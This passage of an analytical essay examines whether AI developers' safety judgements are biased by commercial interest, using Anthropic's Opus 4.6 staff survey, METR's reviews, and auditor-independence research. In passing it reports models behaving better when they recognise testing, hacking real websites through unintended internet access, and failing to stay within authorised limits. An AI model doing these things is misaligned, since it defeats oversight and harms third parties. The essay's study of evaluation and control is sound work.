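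The finding could still have mattered for other reasons. Announcing that a model could replace junior researchers might have alarmed regulators and the public, or it might have impressed investors. The next threshold also required much stronger security, so staff may have been reluctant to admit how close the model was to it. But these possible motives are harder to establish than a delayed launch, and they would not all have favored the same conclusion.

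### METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, used the survey to support the broader conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. The reviewers would probably have disagreed if they had relied only on what Anthropic presented.

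One reason was that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the questionnaire defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, they would all have chosen this answer, and the result would still have been 0 out of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people state any percentage.

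Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that they could estimate the most a model could do when they had not used it much. It also pointed out that AI could dangerously accelerate research without automating all of it, for example if models carried out all the experiments while people still chose the research directions.

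Other objections concern bias more directly. The questionnaire's title referred to the next safety level, and staff read in its opening that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do, and that the selective follow-up might pressure people to give reassuring answers. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and these gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure.

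METR classed the vague answer options and the doubts about staff judgement as significant issues, and the wording, the follow-up and the small sample as minor ones. Its main criticism was therefore that the survey could not support such a confident conclusion, whether or not anybody had been biased. The small sample also limits how confident the conclusion can be. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and none of them had thought replacement likely, up to about a fifth of similar staff could have thought it likely.

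METR also found that "0 out of 16" was wrong. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering something different. In a summary of its original review, published in May, METR (2026) described the error as treating a missing answer as a negative answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, a qualification the report had left out. Both mistakes made the evidence look more reassuring than it was.

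The Risk Report's executive summary was also more reassuring than its detailed analysis. In the analysis, Anthropic wrote that the model was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that the model was "far from" that point and that the risk was "very low". But Anthropic also used "far from" once in the analysis, so the difference may just be loose drafting.

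METR's agreement with the conclusion relied heavily on evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision, so it supports the conclusion more than it supports Anthropic's original confidence. Clifford similarly would have blamed his shipowner just as much if the ship had arrived safely.

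METR also reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage, such as a model secretly tampering with safety research. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk was "very low but not negligible". It again doubted that a small staff survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities, and it worried that the model might behave better when it recognised that it was being tested. METR also said that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks.

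One error in that report probably exaggerated a dangerous ability. Anthropic had published results on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. A bias towards reassurance would not explain an error in this direction.

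### Thresholds that changed

Anthropic also changed some of the standards it used to judge its models. In one trial, experts with access to a model tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical errors out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 errors would have been an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered this threshold to 1.8, so the protocols had to be much better to count as a warning sign. It said that, after further analysis and expert advice, it considered the new threshold more representative of how difficult it is to follow a complex protocol in a real laboratory.

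The protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, so the model would have passed under either standard. Because the change in standard didn't affect this finding, it is weak evidence that the developer wanted to reach it. The change could matter for later models, since the average for Opus 4.5 was 5.6, not far above the old limit. However, the experts in that trial had four days and those working with Opus 4.6 had three, and a fixed limit means little if participants have less time to correct their mistakes.

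Anthropic set the new, higher threshold for AI research in a safety policy that took effect less than three weeks after the company published its finding on Opus 4.6. The new threshold concerns the pace of progress, so it partly addresses METR's objection that research could speed up dangerously without full automation. But Anthropic adopted it just after predicting that its models would soon reach the old threshold.

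Anthropic published four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2025, according to its list of versions. Five more took effect in 2026, from Version 3.0 on 24 February to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. The version from May revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) examined the reworded thresholds in Anthropic's August risk report. He found the new wording of the AI research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. He was more concerned about the biological weapons threshold, which now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise and so leaves out other ways it might help.

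If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects its developer to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects developers to act if a model is obviously dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold. He objects that people in a hurry to release a product will find reasons why a particular crossing should not count, so a commitment is useful only if they keep it even when it seems unnecessary.

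Motivated reasoning predicts this, but a changed threshold does not confirm that motivated reasoning was the cause. Thresholds written before anyone had seen the models are likely to need correcting, and a company may have become willing to accept more risk. If convenience were driving the changes, we would expect Anthropic to relax thresholds that its models were about to reach more often than it tightened others. To test this, someone would have to classify every revision without knowing how the models had performed.

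### The pledge to pause

Version 3.0 also dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic defended breaking its promise by arguing that pausing alone would help less careful competitors, not by claiming that its models had become safer. Someone can believe that argument and still think that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, so the broken promise does not by itself show that Anthropic misjudged the danger.

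However, the belief that a precaution would achieve little is also an estimate, and people may distort it for the same reasons. In the bicycle example, a delay would certainly remove the fault, so the manager should launch if the chance of a fault is below *C*/*L*. Suppose instead that a delay would prevent only a fraction *r* of the harm, because customers would buy an equally dangerous bicycle from a competitor. The threshold is then

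*C*/(*rL*)

If a delay costs €1 million and a faulty launch costs €10 million, a delay that would prevent all the harm is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 10%. If the delay would prevent half the harm, the threshold is 20%. If it would prevent only a tenth, the threshold is 100%, so the delay would merely break even if the batteries were certain to be faulty. A manager who wants to launch can therefore keep her estimate of the fault unchanged and persuade herself that her competitors are reckless, so that a delay would prevent little harm.

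This belief may well be correct, but it is especially hard to test because nobody can observe what competitors would have done if Anthropic had paused. That leaves a lot of room for interpretation and makes it hard for outsiders to show that Anthropic was wrong.

### The August report

In its next risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment here means, roughly, a model pursuing goals that its developers or a reasonable person would reject.

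One of these problems went unnoticed until Anthropic did a large retrospective review, after similar problems at OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during testing and hacked real websites in three incidents.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes another failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that are supposed to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

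In its February report, Anthropic listed these filters among its protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The filters were still off on the contractor platforms at the time, so the rating rested partly on a mistaken belief about the company's safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic retroactively raised the February rating to "low" in August.

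The mistake was convenient, since nobody had to pay for extra monitoring or slow down work with contractors. But a company can accidentally overlook a gap in a complicated system. To suspect willful ignorance, we would need to know that someone had raised the possibility and that managers had declined to check. Anthropic published a serious and embarrassing failure, which counts against deliberate concealment, at least by August.

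The change from "very low" to "low" is hard to interpret because the ratings have no strict numerical definition. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it was less certain and chose "low" out of caution. Anthropic's estimate of the risk may have risen a lot, or the company may have become more careful about which word to use. Mowshowitz thought the risk was at least low and leaned towards "medium", but his scale was also undefined.

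Anthropic had by then developed another way to judge whether a model could replace its researchers. It collected technical problems its staff had already solved, excluding those an earlier model could reliably handle, and measured how often a model could find the cause. Its most capable internal model, which it calls Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test leaves less room for interpretation than the survey did, although Anthropic still had to choose the problems and the 85% figure.

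### Decisions against commercial interest

Developers have also made unfavourable findings when the evidence was unclear. In 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer comfortably rule out that the model needed them. It kept lighter safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model.

OpenAI's framework has two upper levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. According to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), the company treated that model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it gave GPT-6 Astra its first Critical rating for cybersecurity. Only a small group of testers got access to the model's full cyber abilities. Later that month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within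 its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions show that a developer with money at stake doesn't always find its model safe, but they don't rule out a smaller bias. A company might rate a model as dangerous and still underestimate how dangerous it is, or give an unfavourable rating later than an unbiased assessor would.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also a clearer sacrifice than rating GPT-6 Astra Critical, because OpenAI gave up a planned release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers two days after announcing its rating, so the rating restricted the product but did not keep it off the market. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the company's agents had been involved in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, when another incident could have seriously damaged OpenAI. In the worked model, people distort their beliefs less when a mistake would hurt them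 more. An unbiased company would have had the same reason for caution, so the decision fits both motivated belief and unbiased judgment.

A developer may even gain from exaggerating a danger. A developer that calls its model a serious cyber threat is also telling customers and investors that the model is unusually capable, and warnings about powerful AI may help an established company argue for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. These incentives could lead a developer to sincerely overrate its model or deliberately overstate what it can do. They explain a Critical rating better than they explain a cancelled release, because a model that ignores its limits is not an attractive product.

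Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is similarly ambiguous. Axios reports that the company was not slowing its development overall. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be specialised for internal work, that Anthropic may have considered it too dangerous to release, or that it may have worried that a release would help others to advance. Keeping a strong model for its own researchers could also give a developer a commercial advantage.

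Evidence about other developers is harder to compare. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside their developers' control. Elon Musk's company xAI did not take part. Mowshowitz recalls Musk saying that xAI had no safety department because everybody there was responsible for safety. Having no safety department may be a poor way to organise safety work, but it doesn't show how dangerous xAI's staff think their models are.

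Having one assessor examine several companies over the same period provides a useful common standard. If each company first estimated its own risk, METR could see which estimates fell furthest below METR's. But with only four companies, it would be hard to separate the effect of commercial pressure from the effects of differences in their models, staff and safeguards.

### Other explanations for the Opus 4.6 finding

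Strategic misreporting is possible, since Anthropic knew that regulators, customers and competitors would read its reports, but some evidence counts against it. METR saw the survey questions and other internal material, and found Anthropic's public summaries generally consistent with them. Outsiders could question the final result, the more reassuring but inaccurate "0 out of 16", only because Anthropic also published the original 11–3–2 split. A company trying to hide the disagreement would probably have left that split out.

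Individual employees could have misreported too. They knew what the survey was for, and someone who wanted the release to go ahead could have chosen "unlikely" for that reason. Nobody measured what they privately believed or paid them for accuracy, so their answers can't distinguish a distorted belief from a deliberate misreport.

A stronger alternative explanation is that Anthropic had better information. Its staff used the model every day and saw mistakes that outsiders did not see. METR could partly test this explanation because Anthropic shared examples of those mistakes, an analysis of how staff used the model and other unpublished results. This evidence lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but was not enough for METR to accept the conclusion without evidence from elsewhere. The remaining disagreement could reflect what staff had learned from experience and could not easily write down.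 It could also reflect a different view of how much evidence a claim of "very low" risk requires.

Selection could affect the answers in either direction. People who are very worried about AI may avoid or leave a developer, while others may join Anthropic because they are worried and want to make the technology safer.

Honest uncertainty and haste could explain much of the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the testing software and analyse results under time pressure, and that teams in this position may accept changes they do not fully understand. A busy team might write a short questionnaire with badly chosen options, but so might a team that would rather not ask for exact probabilities, and we cannot tell from the documents which explanation is right.

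Developers' critics also have motives. METR does external reviews, so it may benefit if readers conclude that internal ones are inadequate. It also had a reason to be lenient, because it depended on Anthropic for access and Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though Anthropic did not use the veto or request any redactions. A commentator who has warned about AI for years may find weak safety arguments more satisfying to write about than strong ones. But Mowshowitz called the August report a moderately positive surprise and admitted that he had been wrong to doubt the value of such reports, which is some evidence that he was not reflexively hostile.

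None of these cases shows that motivated belief distortion occurred. The Opus 4.6 survey comes closest, because the follow-up, the wording and the miscounted answer could all have made the result more reassuring. But Anthropic had little to gain from that result under its policy, METR reached the same conclusion using other evidence as well, and carelessness could also explain the mistakes.

### What data would identify a motive

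A developer could test for the bias in its own surveys. It could ask staff to rate several models without telling them which one was awaiting release, and tell a randomly chosen half what safeguards a high rating would trigger. If the staff who were told stated lower probabilities for the same model, the cost of the safeguards would have affected their answers. As in the ideal test, staff should answer privately and earn a reward for accuracy.

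The Opus 4.6 question suits this kind of reward because it concerned the following three months. By May 2026, someone could have checked how close the model had come to doing an entry-level researcher's job. If Anthropic had recorded exact probabilities, it could also have compared the errors of employees with many shares and employees with few. This comparison would need to account for experience, because senior staff probably own more shares and also know different things.

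Changes in policy could also help test for this bias. If the pledge to pause had discouraged Anthropic from recognising danger, its risk estimates should have risen after it dropped the pledge in February. At least two of its ratings did rise by August. But by then it had also built more capable models and discovered serious failures, which could have led an unbiased assessor to raise the ratings too. A clearer test would be to have the same people reassess an old model, using the same evidence, after the safeguards required at a threshold had changed.

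If surveys find that staff at AI companies give lower estimates of catastrophic risk than university researchers, the companies may have changed their employees' beliefs, or the difference may come from selection, because the companies hired people who were already less worried. Surveying the same researchers before they joined a company, while they worked there and after they left would be more informative. If their estimates fell when they acquired a financial stake and rose again when they sold it, while those of similar colleagues without a stake stayed the same, selection and general news about AI would not explain this pattern well.

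## Which safeguards reduce self-serving judgement

A developer doesn't need to know whether its staff are biased before adopting a safeguard, but it should know whether the safeguard works. The easiest one is to warn people about the bias. Researchers tried this with negotiators in the lawsuit between the motorcyclist and the driver, but the warning changed neither their predictions of the judge's award nor how often they settled. According to Babcock and colleagues, the negotiators expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. The agents in Moore and colleagues' study similarly underestimated how much their role had affected their valuations. Training staff to recognise motivated reasoning is therefore unlikely to be enough.

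### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Asking people to argue against themselves worked better. In Babcock and colleagues' 1997 experiment, after reading the file, the students in 23 of the 49 pairs were also told in writing that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case. They then had to list the weaknesses in theirs. Their opponents did not see the list.

In the pairs that listed weaknesses, plaintiffs predicted an award only $4,676 higher than defendants did, compared with $21,783 in the other 26 pairs. 96% of these pairs settled, compared with 65% of the others, and their legal costs averaged about $13,000 instead of $27,000. The margin of error is wide, so listing weaknesses could have removed anything from about an eighth of the gap in predictions to all of it.

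After listing weaknesses, the students made less one-sided predictions, but not clearly more accurate ones. Defendants gave the higher prediction about as often as plaintiffs did, but the gap between the two predictions varied more among these pairs (a standard deviation of about $29,000) than among pairs who had not listed weaknesses (about $20,000). A safety team could similarly stop favouring reassuring conclusions and still be badly wrong about a particular model.

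The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher. Some students may just have moved their predictions in the suggested direction. The failure of the earlier warnings makes this less likely, but the experiment had no group that received the warning without making a list.

### Written dissent

At an AI developer, everyone who signs a safety case could first write down the best reasons to think it is wrong, and colleagues who disagree with it could add their own. The experiment supports self-criticism more directly than criticism from colleagues, because the students criticised their own case. Adversarial review goes further by bringing in people who did not help to write the safety case.

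The main practical obstacle is that people may not list weaknesses honestly. The students had nothing to lose because their lists were private. A list of weaknesses in a safety case might reach a regulator or a court, so staff might include only harmless ones. If the developer keeps the list confidential, outsiders can't check whether anybody dealt with the weaknesses.

Staff may also fear losing their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This fear would discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is correct.

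Dissent can also cause false alarms. Suppose ten reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of safe models, independently of one another. If any one of them could block a release, the developer would hold back about 40% of its safe models (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Requiring a written answer to each objection would take staff time but would not automatically delay a release.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much a delay costs and how much is lost when a fault is missed. In the bicycle example, an unnecessary delay costs €1 million. Catching a real fault avoids a loss of €10 million but still requires the delay, so it saves €9 million. A safeguard that catches one more fault is therefore worthwhile if it causes fewer than nine unnecessary delays. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for a frontier model, and people who disagree about the possible harm will disagree about how many false alarms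 to accept.

### Seeing the evidence before the incentive

Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues found that advisers who learn about their commission early give more self-serving advice. *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023) examined whether advisers would choose to protect themselves from this effect.

An adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60% chance of paying the client $2. Product B's chance was equally likely to be 80% or 40%, and one random draw from B gave the adviser evidence of which it was. The adviser also earned 15 cents for recommending a particular product, often the one the evidence counted against.

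In a first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned advisers to see either their commission or the evidence first. All of them knew both before giving advice. When the two conflicted, 79% of advisers who saw the commission first recommended the product that earned them a commission, compared with 62% of those who saw the evidence first. In a further test, advisers who saw both on the same screen behaved much like those who saw the commission first. A briefing that put a model's test results next to its planned release date might therefore do little to reduce self-serving judgement.

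About 5,900 other advisers could choose the order. Some had to give up 5 cents, a third of their commission, if they chose a particular order.

| Advisers | Chose commission first | Chose evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and legal professionals, free choice | 45% | 55% |
| General online sample, free choice | 55% | 45% |
| General online sample, commission first cost 5 cents | 41% | 59% |
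| General online sample, evidence first cost 5 cents | 70% | 30% |

Many advisers were willing to pay to choose when they saw the commission, some to see it first and others to see it later. Those who made more selfish choices in a separate task were more likely to want to see it first. If a developer made blind assessment optional, the people who most needed it might be the least likely to use it.

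The computer gave advisers the order they chose only three quarters of the time, which allowed Saccardo and Serra-Garcia to separate the effect of the order from differences between the advisers who chose each order. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who saw the commission first were 19.5 percentage points more likely than those who saw it later to recommend the product that earned them a commission against the evidence. Among advisers who got the opposite order, there was almost no difference. These results imply that about half of the 19.5 points came from the order itself and half from who chose it.

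Even advisers who wanted to see the commission first were 9.8 percentage points less likely to give self-serving advice when the computer showed them the evidence first. This is a reason to make blind assessment compulsory.

Seeing the evidence before the commission made advice more honest, but the effect on beliefs was much smaller, and this experiment gives only weak evidence that it made them less biased. After a draw from product B that paid nothing, an unbiased adviser should put the chance that B was the worse version at 75%. When such a draw conflicted with the commission, the estimates imply a belief of about 59% among advisers who chose to see the evidence first and did so, and about 57% among those who chose to see the commission first and did so. Those who saw the commission first also responded less to evidence that suited them, so inattention explains part of the difference.

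### Assessors who do not know the consequences

A developer could ask assessors to judge a model's abilities before they learn what safeguards a high rating would require. But employees already know their company wants to release its models, and they can read its published safety policy. Babcock and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem with hiding people's roles in a lawsuit, since someone who has been in an accident knows which side he is on.

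The developer could hide some of this information by giving assessors unlabelled results from several models, old and new. The assessors would record their estimates before learning which model was awaiting release. Someone who does not gain from the release should set the order in which assessors receive information. In another experiment by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, outsiders who chose the order for an adviser were more likely to put the evidence first when they were paid for good advice than when they were paid for self-serving advice.

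Assessors who know less about a model may raise more false alarms. For example, they might not know that it scored well on a test only because the answers had leaked into its training data. The developer could measure this problem by having them assess older models that have since proved harmless. If they flagged three out of 20, their false-alarm rate would be about 15%.

### Rules written before the tests

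None of these experiments tested rules written in advance, but two indirectly support using them. Advisers who saw the evidence first gave less self-serving advice, and negotiators who predicted the judge's award before they learned their role settled more often. In both cases, people had to form a judgement before they knew which answer would benefit them. Deciding which results would count as dangerous before seeing them might help in the same way.

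A rule written in advance would give weaker protection against self-serving judgement when whoever writes it already knows which result they would prefer, and an AI developer knows from the start that it would prefer to find its model safe. The rule can stop the developer from moving the threshold after a bad result, but not from choosing a lenient threshold to begin with. An outsider would have to approve the rule to prevent that.

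A decision rule for Anthropic's survey of 16 employees would have to specify how many must say that a model could replace an entry-level researcher before the developer treats it as dangerous. Suppose that 30% of staff would say so if it were true, and 10% would say so by mistake if it were not. Requiring more positive answers would then reduce false alarms but make the developer more likely to miss a dangerous model.

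| Rule for a survey of 16 | Chance of flagging a model that has the ability | Chance of flagging a model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| At least three positive answers | 90% | 21% |
| At least five positive answers | 55% | 2% |

A developer could reasonably choose either rule, but if it waits until it has seen four positive answers, it can choose whichever gives the result it wants. The developer should also state in the rule whom it will contact afterwards, so that it doesn't recheck only the alarming answers.

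The main obstacle is that rules become outdated as tests get too easy and experts learn more about what makes an ability dangerous. A developer could change a rule when necessary but report each result under both the old and new versions. Readers can make this comparison with Anthropic's figures for the virus protocol trial.

### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

The best test of an institutional change comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, some of its most polluting factories have had to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

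During the two-year reform, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent independent engineers to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings closer to the engineers'.

Under the reform, auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories outside the reform reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. Many auditors under the old system had therefore probably not taken all the readings they reported.

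Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they also reported more pollution under the new one. The change in their reports must have come from the new system's conditions, rather than from honest auditors being more willing to join it.

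Factories in the reformed system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The proportion of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group enlarged the average reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings.

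The factories received random assignment, central payment and repeat readings together, so the experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed. The accuracy bonus began a year later, when reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from being known as lenient, even with some repeat readings.

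An auditor who invents a reading knows that it is false, so the reform mainly reduced deliberate misreporting. It is less clear whether the reform would also correct sincere bias, because Moore and colleagues found that agents favoured their own side even when they earned a fixed fee. But an auditor whom the factory can't rehire or dismiss has less reason to hope that the factory is clean, which should reduce both misreporting and bias.

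### Evaluators whom the developer does not choose

A similar system for AI would collect fees from developers, assign evaluators at random from a qualified list, and have a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would matter even if every evaluator were unbiased. Suppose five equally competent evaluators would put the same risk at 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. If the developer chooses the one with the lowest estimate, the published estimate will be 6%. With random assignment, it will average 10%.

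One obstacle is that nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model would be in use, whereas engineers can measure pollution again. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to know whether test results apply outside the test's specific settings. Two evaluators could agree and both be wrong. Paying them for accuracy would also be difficult, because the correct answer may never be known.

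There are also few qualified evaluators, and they need access to trade secrets. The Gujarat factories had good reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator's penalties had cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. An AI evaluator's report will have less effect if nobody has the power to act on it.

Independence could also increase false alarms. An evaluator who loses nothing from a delay but would be blamed for missing a danger has a reason to overstate the risk. In Gujarat, the bonus rewarded accurate readings rather than high ones. A second AI evaluator should likewise check alarming findings as well as reassuring ones.

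### Why disclosure can fail

Disclosing a conflict of interest is much easier than removing it, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. People who know about an adviser's conflict still do not discount the advice enough. The adviser may also exaggerate more, either to offset the expected discount or because exaggerating feels more acceptable after giving a warning.

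Suppose an employee who owns shares in the company believes a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If she doesn't disclose the shares, she says 7%, and her readers believe her. If she does disclose them, she says 4%, and her readers add 2 points to allow for her bias. They then believe 6%, which is further from her real estimate than 7%.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), the same researchers examined both reasons for the extra exaggeration and modelled when disclosure backfires. But laboratory experiments have produced mixed results on how well disclosure works. Cain and Banker argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that disclosure has worked best in experiments that made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. If so, we can learn little from those successes about disclosure by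 an adviser who sincerely believes her convenient estimate.

Reputation can sometimes replace disclosure as a safeguard. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers gave clients information about the value of jars of coins. They found that mandatory disclosure could make the advice more self-serving and might be unnecessary when advisers competed for clients. This may not apply to AI evaluators, because the person who relies on the report is usually not the client. Evaluators who compete for a developer's business may gain more from a reputation for leniency, as Gujarat's auditors did.

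Nearly everyone inside an AI developer has a stake in the company, so disclosing that assessors own shares would not help readers decide whom to believe. It could also lead readers to dismiss a sound assessment. Publishing the evidence is more useful. METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's survey by examining the questions and results, and knowing who owned shares would not have revealed them.

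### Embedded evaluators in December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. By December, both companies had signed up evaluators, and some work had begun at Anthropic.

Six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems by 15 October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company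 Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Even if they started on 16 November, they would not finish until mid-March 2027.

| Evaluator | Progress | What it may publish |
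|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Had access by 15 October | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviewing part of the August risk report in October | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Early stage in October | Less than METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreement signed in November | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |

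The developers chose all of these evaluators, so none of the arrangements includes the random assignment used in Gujarat. Anthropic's choice of METR suggests it wasn't looking for a lenient reviewer, since METR had already criticised its evidence on Opus 4.6. But METR had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, and a developer could replace a critical evaluator the following year.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, while nonprofits in its pilot projects would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. The self-funded nonprofits avoid this conflict, but they may struggle to afford enough staff. Faculty's position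 is closer to that of Gujarat's auditors under the old system.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's earlier review, but it can no longer block publication of METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. An important difference is that a bank does not choose its regulator.

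OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

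These terms could prevent false accusations based on one employee's mistake, but could also keep a true warning out of the report if no document supports it. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because they do not provide employee-level access.

### A voluntary accord and a legal duty

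On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reported in October that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and who they would report to. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an evaluator of its choice and giving it very little access.

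Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring an audit. This could prevent a developer from abandoning audits when they become inconvenient, but it would not by itself make the auditors independent. Factories in Gujarat were also legally required to submit audits, and the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity if they didn't. Their auditors still reported false readings until Duflo and colleagues changed who appointed them, paid them and checked their work.
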